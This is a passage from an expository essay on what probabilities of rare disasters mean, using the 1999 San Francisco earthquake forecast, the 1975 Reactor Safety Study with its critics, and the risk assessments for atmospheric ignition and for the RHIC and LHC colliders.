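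Interpreting the 0.70 as an objective chance works no better, because the figure is an average over rival descriptions of the faults, at most one of which can be exactly right. Like the 62% for Lewis's coin, the average need not equal the chance under any of those descriptions.

Freedman and Stark concluded that the probability is a property of a mathematical model. We can learn about the Earth from such a model only if somebody has shown that the two correspond. Stark gives the example of the usual model of a fair coin, which predicts how often runs of heads and tails occur. With enough tosses, people have found that model slightly wrong, because a coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time. Nobody can collect thousands of large Bay Area earthquakes to test an earthquake model in the same way.

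### What the ± 0.1 could measure

The working group described the 0.1 as one standard deviation. It is too large to be the simulation's sampling error, which would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 0.01, even if each of the 2,000 runs had produced only a yes or a no.

The ± 0.1 makes more sense as the spread among the alternatives in the tree. If path *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives a 30-year probability of *p*ᵢ, the standard deviation around the weighted average *p* is √(Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *p*)²). Two equally weighted models with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 0.7 ± 0.1. On this reading, the 0.1 measures how much the result depends on choices that the experts recognized as unsettled.

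An assumption shared by every path adds nothing to the spread, even if it is false. The 1999 group let segments of one fault break together but did not let a rupture jump from one fault to another. When USGS allowed such jumps in its 2015 forecast for all of California, the 30-year probability of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more rose from about 4.7% to about 7.0%. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue more generally that a slight error in the structure of a non-linear model can make its probabilities seriously misleading for decisions.

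For someone whose credence is 0.70, the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the earthquake happens is 70 cents however much the models disagree, so the 0.1 is not a margin of error on her bet. The spread does affect how resilient her credence is, because research that eliminates some of the models will move it.

### How much of the number comes from the Earth

Like the earthquake forecast, the 4.3% probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon came from a computer model. If a model's output could not describe the world, neither probability would. The relevant difference between the two forecasts is how well people have tested the models.

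The long-run rates in the 1999 model are fairly well constrained. Satellite measurements constrain the total slip across the faults, and each fault's slip limits how often it can rupture. The model also reproduced the observed ratio of small to large earthquakes, which nobody had built into it. Other researchers, using different methods, estimated 0.043 and 0.054 earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more a year. If earthquakes occurred at a constant rate, those estimates would give 30-year probabilities of 72% and 80%.

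The assumptions about timing are much weaker. A segment that ruptures every 212 years on average, and last ruptured in 1906, has a 13% probability of rupturing between 2000 and 2030 if the rate is constant. In the Brownian model, the probability depends on the aperiodicity, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between ruptures divided by their average. The group used aperiodicities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which give probabilities of about 4%, 13% and 16% before including the influence of other faults. All four calculations use the same average rate of earthquakes.

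The 1999 group took comfort from the stability of the regional total, which had been 0.67 in 1990. But the probability for the northern Hayward segment had fallen from 0.28 to 0.16, and that for the Santa Cruz Mountains segment had risen from almost 0 to 0.10. Adding five faults had raised the total, while allowing for the stress released by the 1906 earthquake and for larger but rarer earthquakes had lowered it. Because the two totals agree only because these changes cancelled, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Freedman and Stark's conclusion therefore seems right about the timing of earthquakes but too strong about their average rate.

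### Reading the forecast as a credence

They also dismiss degrees of belief too quickly. In the averaging formula, each *p*ᵢ can be the probability that one model gives, and each *w*ᵢ the experts' confidence in that model. That makes 0.70 a fact about experts' opinions, but these experts had examined the faults, so their opinions are informative in the same way as a doctor's opinion of a patient she has examined.

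It is harder to say whose credence this probability is. Some specialists judged how fault segments break together, others judged how much the segments creep, and fifteen people weighted the models of earthquake timing. The group published the final result as its preferred value, but nobody had to believe it.

The weights are also peculiar as degrees of belief. They would be credences in the ordinary sense if exactly one path through the tree were true and each weight were somebody's confidence that it was that one. But the fifteen scientists judged the quality of the data and whether a model was appropriate for a segment. The constant-rate model was one of their options even though, as the group admitted, it conflicts with the physics of stress building up on a fault. A scientist can give such a model some weight because it needs little data, without thinking that it might be literally true.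 Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have both conceptual and practical drawbacks in this field. (PSHA stands for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, the standard method for estimating how often the ground will shake hard.)

These problems make 0.70 a rough expression of expert opinion. It is still more than a feature of a computer program, and a homeowner with no better information would be wise to use a probability close to it.

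### Marzocchi and Jordan's trials

A different reply is to try to recover a frequency that data can contradict. In *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) propose that scientists specify an "experimental concept" from outside the model. This is a collection of data, some observed and some still to come, that the scientists judge to be exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability.

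For example, we might record each year whether shaking at a given place exceeds a given strength. If the years are exchangeable, three years with strong shaking at the start of a decade are as probable as three at the end. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless yes-or-no sequence exchangeable has to treat it like tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Here the bias is the long-run frequency of years with strong shaking, which is a property of the Earth. The experts' weighted alternatives are opinions about its value.

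Marzocchi and Jordan (2018) develop the test in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*. Its null hypothesis is that the real Earth's behaviour is like a random draw from the behaviours the experts allowed for, in proportion to the weights they assigned. If the data are too improbable under that hypothesis, the model has an "ontological error", meaning that the truth probably lies outside the alternatives its makers considered.

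Suppose experts give equal weight to annual frequencies of 2% and 4%, and the shaking then exceeds the limit in 5 of 50 years. The probability of five or more such years is about 0.3% if the frequency is 2% and 4.9% if it is 4%, so the average is 2.6%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so we would reject the whole set of alternatives, including the experts' uncertainty about which frequency was right.

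This answers the objection that nobody can test such models, but exchangeability is itself a judgement. If stress builds up on a single fault between ruptures, a year soon after a large earthquake is not exchangeable with a year two centuries later. Marzocchi and Jordan allow for this by requiring exchangeability only among cases that share certain explanatory variables, such as the time since the last rupture. Including more variables leaves fewer comparable years.

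The 1999 forecast could count as one trial among successive 30-year periods in the Bay region, or among 30-year forecasts for many regions of the world. The first choice assumes that the region's chance of an earthquake stays the same from one period to the next. The second assumes that forecasters are about equally reliable in California and Japan. Choosing between them is the reference class problem again. Marzocchi and Jordan point out that different experimental concepts test different features of a model, and that scientists can test the concepts themselves. But neither point identifies a single collection of trials in which 0.7 is the correct frequency.

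The method works best when there are many trials. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* compared 51,625 next-day forecasts from 27 models with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between 2007 and 2018. About 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, but only two-thirds were consistent with their locations. These tests can expose a bad model within a few years, but their results apply to forecasts of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake over 30 years only if large earthquakes follow the same patterns as small ones.

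### Later forecasts and the outcome so far

In 2003 a new edition of the USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* replaced the 70% estimate with 62% for the years 2002 to 2031. It used more data and a fuller analysis of the effect of the 1906 earthquake. The 2008 statewide forecast gave 63% for the 30 years from 2007, and after the 2015 revision the USGS gave 72% for the 30 years from 2014. At a constant rate, 62% corresponds to about 3.2 large earthquakes per century and 72% to about 4.2. These figures are all within 10 percentage points of the original estimate, though they cover different periods and rest on much of the same evidence.

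No earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more struck the region between 2000 and the end of 2024, and apparently none has since, as of October 2026. The largest was the South Napa earthquake of August 2014, at magnitude 6.0. The absence of a larger one is only mild evidence against the forecast. At the constant rate that gives 70% over 30 years, there was a 34% chance of no earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more by now, and there is a 12% chance of one before the 30 years end.

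Suppose that in 1999 you thought 0.7 and 0.5 were equally likely to be the right probability of a large earthquake before 2030. If one strikes by then, your confidence in 0.7 should rise from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. If none does, it should fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. Either way, you will still be unsure which figure was right.

Distinguishing a 30-year probability of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take about 37 periods of 30 years, or some 1,100 years of records, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting 0.5 and a 20% risk of failing to detect 0.7. Even this calculation assumes that the periods are independent and have the same chance of an earthquake. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* reports the same difficulty for maps of expected shaking. Each area has only one history of earthquakes, so it is hard to tell whether stronger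 shaking than the map predicted is due to chance or an error in the map.

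## A reactor meltdown: probability over an unknown frequency

Reactor accidents are closer to repeated trials than earthquakes are, because engineers have built hundreds of power reactors to similar designs. The most feared accident is a core melt. The core is the uranium fuel that produces a reactor's heat, and radioactive decay keeps heating it after the chain reaction stops. If all the cooling systems fail, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

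In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of the worst kind of accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. In 1972 a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began a much fuller analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

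By then, commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. This record was far too short to confirm the estimate. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no core melt in 200 reactor-years would have been 82%. So Rasmussen's team calculated the rate from the failures of individual parts.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. On one path, the pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails and the core melts. A fault tree runs backwards, from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers have data on pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, so they can use a fault tree to estimate how often a system would fail, even if it never has.

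Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose both pumps need the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The cooling fails if the power fails or both pumps do, which happens about 1.1 times in 1,000. If the coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, a pipe break followed by a cooling failure leads to a core melt about once in 900,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of such paths and added up the frequencies of the ones that mattered.

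The power supply in this example is a common cause, which can disable several parts at once. An engineer who overlooked it would get an answer that is too low by a factor of 11.

### The Lewis committee

In 1977 the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. The study had very little data on some failures, and it had not carried some uncertainties through to the final result. Rasmussen's team had also examined only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between reactors.

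The committee was especially scathing about a calculation of common-cause failures. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took the square root of the product of these two figures and got 10⁻⁹.

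Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They also gave the proper formula, the weighted average *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. With equal confidence in the two models, the answer is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the team's figure. Even someone with 1% confidence in the second model should say 10⁻⁸.

The committee did not object to degrees of belief as such. Its members pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack are also subjective probabilities, yet agree remarkably well with race results over the long run. They likewise trusted engineers' judgements about familiar equipment, but were more cautious about events nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting.

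In January 1979 the NRC said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. Others thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

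### Kaplan and Garrick's two words

If a probability is a degree of belief, it is puzzling to put error bars on one. Asking an engineer how sure she is of her probability of 1 in 20,000 seems to mean asking how confident she is in her own confidence. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that this question made no sense as worded but had a valid idea behind it. They proposed using different words for the two things that people call probability.

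They reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which is a definite number even if the trials are only imagined. To define the frequency of an accident at one plant, they imagined running that plant for millions and millions of years and counting the accidents. They used "probability" for a state of knowledge. To fix its scale, they imagined a blind draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. They defined a probability of 0.632 as your confidence that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. You can compare your confidence in any other event with that, including an event that can happen only once.

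Nobody has run the plant for millions of years, so the frequency, which they wrote as φ, is unknown. An engineer expresses what she knows about it by drawing a probability curve *p*(φ) over its possible values. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency". The error bars now describe something definite, because a 90% range is one that she is 90% confident contains the frequency. Her probability for a core melt in a single year is the mean of the curve:

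*P* = ∫ φ *p*(φ) dφ.

This is the calculation for the coin of unknown bias, with core melts in place of heads.

Two engineers can have the same mean and very different curves. Ann is fairly sure of the frequency of core melts in a group of identical reactors. She puts 50% probability on 0.8 per 10,000 reactor-years and 50% on 1.2, so her mean is 1 per 10,000. Bill puts 90% on 0.1 and 10% on 9.1, because he suspects a serious flaw in the design. His mean is also 1 per 10,000 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1 = 1).

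| | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt in the next reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, after 1,000 reactor-years without a core melt | 1 in 10,040 | 1 in 20,400 |
| The same, after one reactor-year with a core melt | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| At least one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 62% | 19% |

Ann and Bill should accept the same bets about one reactor in one year. The width of the curve matters once they can learn from new evidence or have more than one trial to predict. Both expect an average of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, but Bill's average comes mostly from a 10% chance that the frequency is high enough to produce about nine.

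The distinction also affects how to read the study's 1 in 20,000. Rasmussen's team generally reported the median of a curve, the value with half the weight on either side. They used lognormal curves, whose long tail towards high frequencies puts the mean above the median. If 90% of the weight lies within the factor of 5 either side of the median, a median of 1 in 20,000 gives a mean of about 1 in 12,400. If the factor should have been 20, the same median gives a mean of about 1 in 3,800. Lewis and colleagues treated the choice between median and mean as a matter of clear presentation. But if they were right that the bounds were too narrow, and the median was about right, the probability of a core melt was higher than it looked.

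### De Finetti's theorem

The "true frequency" in this scheme looks like an objective chance. De Finetti did not believe in objective chances, but his representation theorem justifies the same calculation without them. The theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with the earthquake tests, applies to exchangeable trials, which are trials whose order makes no difference to your probabilities.

The theorem says that if you regard an endless sequence of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable, there is exactly one curve *p*(φ) for which your probability of any particular pattern, with *k* occurrences in *n* trials, is

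∫ φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *p*(φ) dφ.

This is the probability you would have if you believed in a fixed frequency φ but were unsure of its value. If the order of the trials makes no difference to your credences, they have this form even if you don't believe such a frequency exists.

To see why, imagine a very large number of trials, *N*, and suppose you know only that the event occurs in *K* of them. Since order makes no difference to you, every arrangement of those *K* occurrences is equally likely. The first few trials are then like draws from an urn with *N* balls, *K* of them red. Taking a few balls from a huge urn hardly changes the mixture, so the draws are like tosses of a coin with bias *K*/*N*. In fact you don't know *K*, so your overall credence is an average over the possible urns, weighted by how probable you think each proportion is. As *N* grows without limit, those weights become the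 curve.

This works only if the sequence is extendable. If an urn holds one red and one white ball and we draw both, red first and white first are equally likely, so the two draws are exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. No curve over φ can reproduce this, because the probability of two reds would be the average of φ², which is zero only if φ is certainly zero, and then red could never come up.

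An engineer who regards reactor-years as exchangeable therefore has a probability-of-frequency curve, even if she never draws it. But reactor-years are not quite exchangeable. Lewis and colleagues noted that many reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of 10. The NRC study warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, because designs were expected to improve. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with differences between plants by applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, in two stages. They first used the records of similar plants to produce a curve for how the frequency varies from plant to plant. They then adjusted that curve for a particular plant using its own record.

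### When there is only one trial

De Finetti's assumption that the order of trials doesn't matter has no content when there is only one trial. His formula for one occurrence in one trial gives the mean of the curve, and infinitely many curves have the same mean. If someone gives human extinction this century a probability of 10%, her bets on extinction can't show whether she is sure that the frequency is 10% or thinks the outcome is already decided and is 10% confident that it is extinction.

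Kaplan and Garrick can reply that the run of trials may be imaginary. For a reactor, the thought experiment is fairly clear. The design and maintenance rules stay the same, while the weather, the timing of breakdowns and the operators' slips vary. But somebody still has to decide which facts to hold fixed. The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on factors such as the metal's copper content. The copper content varies from trial to trial if the question is about a weld picked at random, but it is fixed and merely unknown if the question is about one particular weld.

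Bill's curve could come from such a case. Suppose that 10% of plants have a bad weld, which raises the frequency of core melts from 0.1 to 9.1 per 10,000 reactor-years. If every imagined trial keeps this plant's weld, the frequency is one of those two numbers, and Bill's curve has two spikes far apart. If every trial draws a new weld at random, the frequency is exactly 1 per 10,000, so the curve has the same mean but no width.

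Engineers can decide what to hold fixed across imagined reruns by asking what they want to know. A plant owner who can inspect the weld, for example, will treat it as fixed. No similar practice settles whether reruns of a century of human history should keep the same political leaders, scientific discoveries or difficulty of controlling AI. The width of the curve depends on that choice, so two people who disagree about the width may only have imagined different reruns. The mean is a degree of belief about the actual century and doesn't require any reruns. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point when they offered the coupon basket as a standard for one-time events with no frequency information.

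In *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues rely less on imagined trials and interpret the format as a subjective probability distribution over models, each of which describes a mechanism that might be producing the events. The width of the curve then shows how much the models' probabilities differ, as the ± 0.1 does in the San Francisco forecast. This interpretation works for a single event if there are models that give it a probability. Somebody may also be unsure what probability she would reach after more thought, but that uncertainty is about her own judgement, not about a frequency.

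### Accidents nobody has thought of

A fault tree contains only the failures its makers thought of. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study admitted that it could not prove its list complete, but considered it unlikely that it had missed anything that would change the overall risk significantly. The Lewis committee was divided. Some members thought missing accidents might at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a machine as complex as a reactor.

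Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line called "other" to the list, to cover every scenario not already on it. The list is then logically complete, and the remaining question is what probability to assign to the new line. They argued that there is always some evidence about that probability, because no such accident has happened yet, or it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem can be applied to this evidence in the usual way.

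Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, deny that this is possible. Their example is a shutdown at a Texas plant in December 1995, when 3 of 57 control rods stopped slightly above the bottom of the core. Investigators found that fuel assemblies exposed to radiation were becoming prone to buckling, a problem nobody had known about in reactors of that type. Because the design included a safety margin, the rods had still gone in far enough to work. Wortman and Kee argue that an undiscovered failure lies outside the information engineers have at the time, so its probability given that information is undefined.

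This goes too far. In standard probability theory, an event can have a probability given today's information without being part of that information. Otherwise nobody could give a probability for tomorrow's rain. People can understand the claim "Something that is not on our list will melt a core next year" now and check it later, so they can have a credence in it. Wortman and Kee are right, though, that no fault tree will supply its probability.

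Bayes' theorem does not supply it either. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. If none of them included an accident of the "other" kind, someone who starts with equal weight on every frequency from 0 to 1 can use Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1/302 for the next reactor-year. That is 66 times the study's figure for core melts of every kind. Someone else starts with 99% of the weight on a frequency of one in a million and 1% on one in a thousand. After the same 300 reactor-years, her probability falls from about 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 119,000. Both people have applied the theorem correctly, but their answers differ by a factor of almost 400.

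The record has so little effect because it is too short to distinguish between low frequencies. If unlisted accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, there is a 97% chance of seeing none in 300. If they happen once in a million, the chance is nearly 100%. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probabilities, but they gave no rule for choosing the starting curve, and the result here depends almost entirely on that curve.

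The evidence is also weaker than it sounds. If engineers add every surprise to the list after it happens, the "other" line will always show zero accidents, however often surprises occur. A fairer test would leave an old list unchanged and count the later accidents that were not on it.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted.

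Power reactors around the world have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. In that time there have been three accidents, or about 1 per 7,000 reactor-years, and five melted cores, or about 1 per 4,000. Which count to use depends on whether the five melts are exchangeable. The same wave hit all three Fukushima reactors, so their core melts are much weaker evidence than three at unrelated plants would be. At the study's central rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect about one accident over this period, and the probability of three or more is 8%. That rate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but a rate five times higher, at the upper edge of the study's error bounds, would fit the record well.

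Rasmussen's team made no claims about Soviet reactors, however. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of at least one was 22%, so the American record does not contradict the study. The record counts more heavily against the view that the study was far too pessimistic. If the factor of 12 from Science Applications, Inc. applied to core melts, the rate would be 1 in 240,000, and the probability of at least one would have been about 2%.

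We can also update the study's curve, taking its mean to be 1 in 12,400, as before, and treating all American reactor-years as exchangeable.

One core melt after about 500 reactor-years raises the mean to about 1 in 5,500, and the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then without another melt bring it back to about 1 in 9,400. Kaplan and Garrick had this kind of learning in mind, and it works because reactors kept running after the accident.

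The accidents also allow a rough version of the test with an old list of hazards. Three Mile Island was the kind of accident the study had emphasized, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC was neglecting the study's warnings about small coolant leaks and human error. Fukushima began with an earthquake and a flood. Rasmussen's team had considered both but concluded that such events added almost nothing to the risk, a conclusion Lewis and colleagues found unconvincing. So the team had listed the hazard but given it too little weight for a plant like Fukushima.

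Some of the details were still a surprise. *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018) attributes the loss of cooling in Fukushima's first reactor to an incomplete understanding of how its valves would behave in damaged conditions. Garrick still regarded incompleteness as the leading criticism of risk analysis, 37 years after he and Kaplan had proposed a line for it in the list of scenarios. He thought analysts knew how to make their studies more complete but often chose not to because regulations did not require it.

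## A physics experiment that destroys the Earth: probability that a calculation is wrong

Engineers could revise their estimates after Three Mile Island because other reactors kept running. An experiment that destroyed the Earth would leave nobody to revise the estimate, so physicists have had to judge such experiments in advance. They did this in the 1940s, when some of them feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and around 1999, when members of the public asked whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. In both cases, most of the uncertainty was about whether the physicists' reasoning was right.

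### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division, described the episode in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations and found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react.

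Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Where the physics was uncertain, the three assumed the most dangerous value, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

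They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they also mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

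### Three in a million

The number usually attached to this episode comes from a March 1959 article in the *American Weekly*. The writer Pearl Buck reported there that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also give the figure as three in a million, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

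The evidence that Compton said this is weak, because it consists of one second-hand report from 14 years after the test. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. These explanations don't fit together well, since the figure is Buck's mistake in the first and Compton's invention in the second. Kent infers that Compton did say it, because as far as he knows Compton never corrected Buck. But Compton died only three years after the report, so his silence proves little. In any case, Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived such a number.

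Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite. During the test he worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. He was more guarded soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

If air cannot sustain the reaction, the chance of ignition was zero however many bombs went off. If a bomb of that size was enough to start it, ignition was close to certain. So a credence of three in a million that the air would ignite would have come almost entirely from the possibility that the physicists had made a mistake. In the averaging formula, each *p*ᵢ is close to 0 or 1, as it was for the orbits of asteroid 2024 YR4. But the asteroid's possible orbits all obeyed the same laws, whereas the possibilities here include different accounts of how nitrogen behaves.

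This is also why a single test was so informative. After the first explosion, on 16 July 1945, nobody had much reason to fear that another bomb of the same size would ignite the air. We would learn far less about the next thirty years of earthquakes in San Francisco from thirty years without a large one.

### Cosmic rays as natural experiments

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashed gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it started, the laboratory commissioned a safety review from four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered whether the collisions could create a black hole, turn empty space into a different state that would spread across the universe, or produce a dangerous strangelet.

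A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, large pieces of strange matter would have to be stable, and small ones would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would also have to produce a small piece with negative charge, which could then attract and absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Jaffe and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

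They also looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei that collide with other nuclei. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and empty space is still in its usual state. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the reviewers put the probability that it would change the state of empty space below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

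The reviewers estimated the risk from strangelets using the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect its surface from cosmic rays. Depending on the assumptions, they found that the probability of a disaster during RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or only below 10⁻⁵. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate of stellar explosions instead. Strangelets made in space would be swept into new stars and blow them apart, so the low rate of such explosions limits how often collisions can produce strangelets. Their main upper bound on the probability of a disaster was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the ten years.

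### Kent's critique

Kent objected that these figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates. They are consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. But someone who relies only on the bound has to ask whether she would go ahead if the risk were that high.

On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions that yield any bound, the Moon has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 runs of RHIC. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, which is the bound, the expected number made on the Moon so far would be one, and the probability of none would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk that high. The risk would have to be three times higher for the Moon's survival to be less than 5% likely.

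Kent also multiplied the bounds by the world's population of 6 billion. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120 expected deaths, and 10⁻⁵ gives 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called this multiplication "absurd".

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over those 50 million decades, their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade adds up to 1, so it does not exclude a high probability that such a run would destroy the Earth. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent criticized them.

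In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had already argued that deriving a bound from observations requires theoretical assumptions, and that we must be at least as sure of those assumptions as we want to be of the bound. He then looked for assumptions that might fail. Strangelets made on the Moon might move so fast that they break up before they come to rest, while those made at RHIC might be slow enough to survive. Perhaps only collisions between two very heavy nuclei produce strangelets, and then the Moon provides no useful bound. If strangelets last between a millionth of a second and a million years, they could destroy the Earth but would decay in space before reaching a star.

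Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently strange assumptions would remove both bounds, but replied that such assumptions do not make a dangerous strangelet at RHIC any more likely. Their case, they said, rested on theory, where several independent arguments would have to fail at once. This is a good reply, but it means that the cosmic-ray figures are much less reassuring than they seemed. Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments.

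### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised the same questions in 2008. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

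The comparison is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, although nobody has detected that radiation directly. They added that if a black hole lasted and had an electric charge, the Earth would stop even a fast one. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop neutral ones too, and these stars have survived for a very long time.

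The Earth's own survival is also limited as evidence because observers exist only in places that have escaped destruction, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if disasters destroyed most planets, the inhabitants of the surviving ones would see a long and safe past. Distant white dwarfs do not raise this problem, because we would still be here if they had been destroyed.

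To correct a flawed safety argument, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a new bound from the ages of planets, and found that such disasters happen to a planet at most once in a billion years. They reasoned that if disasters were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this is a fundamental error, because if disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for 4 billion years is the same whenever it formed.

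### The probability that the argument is flawed

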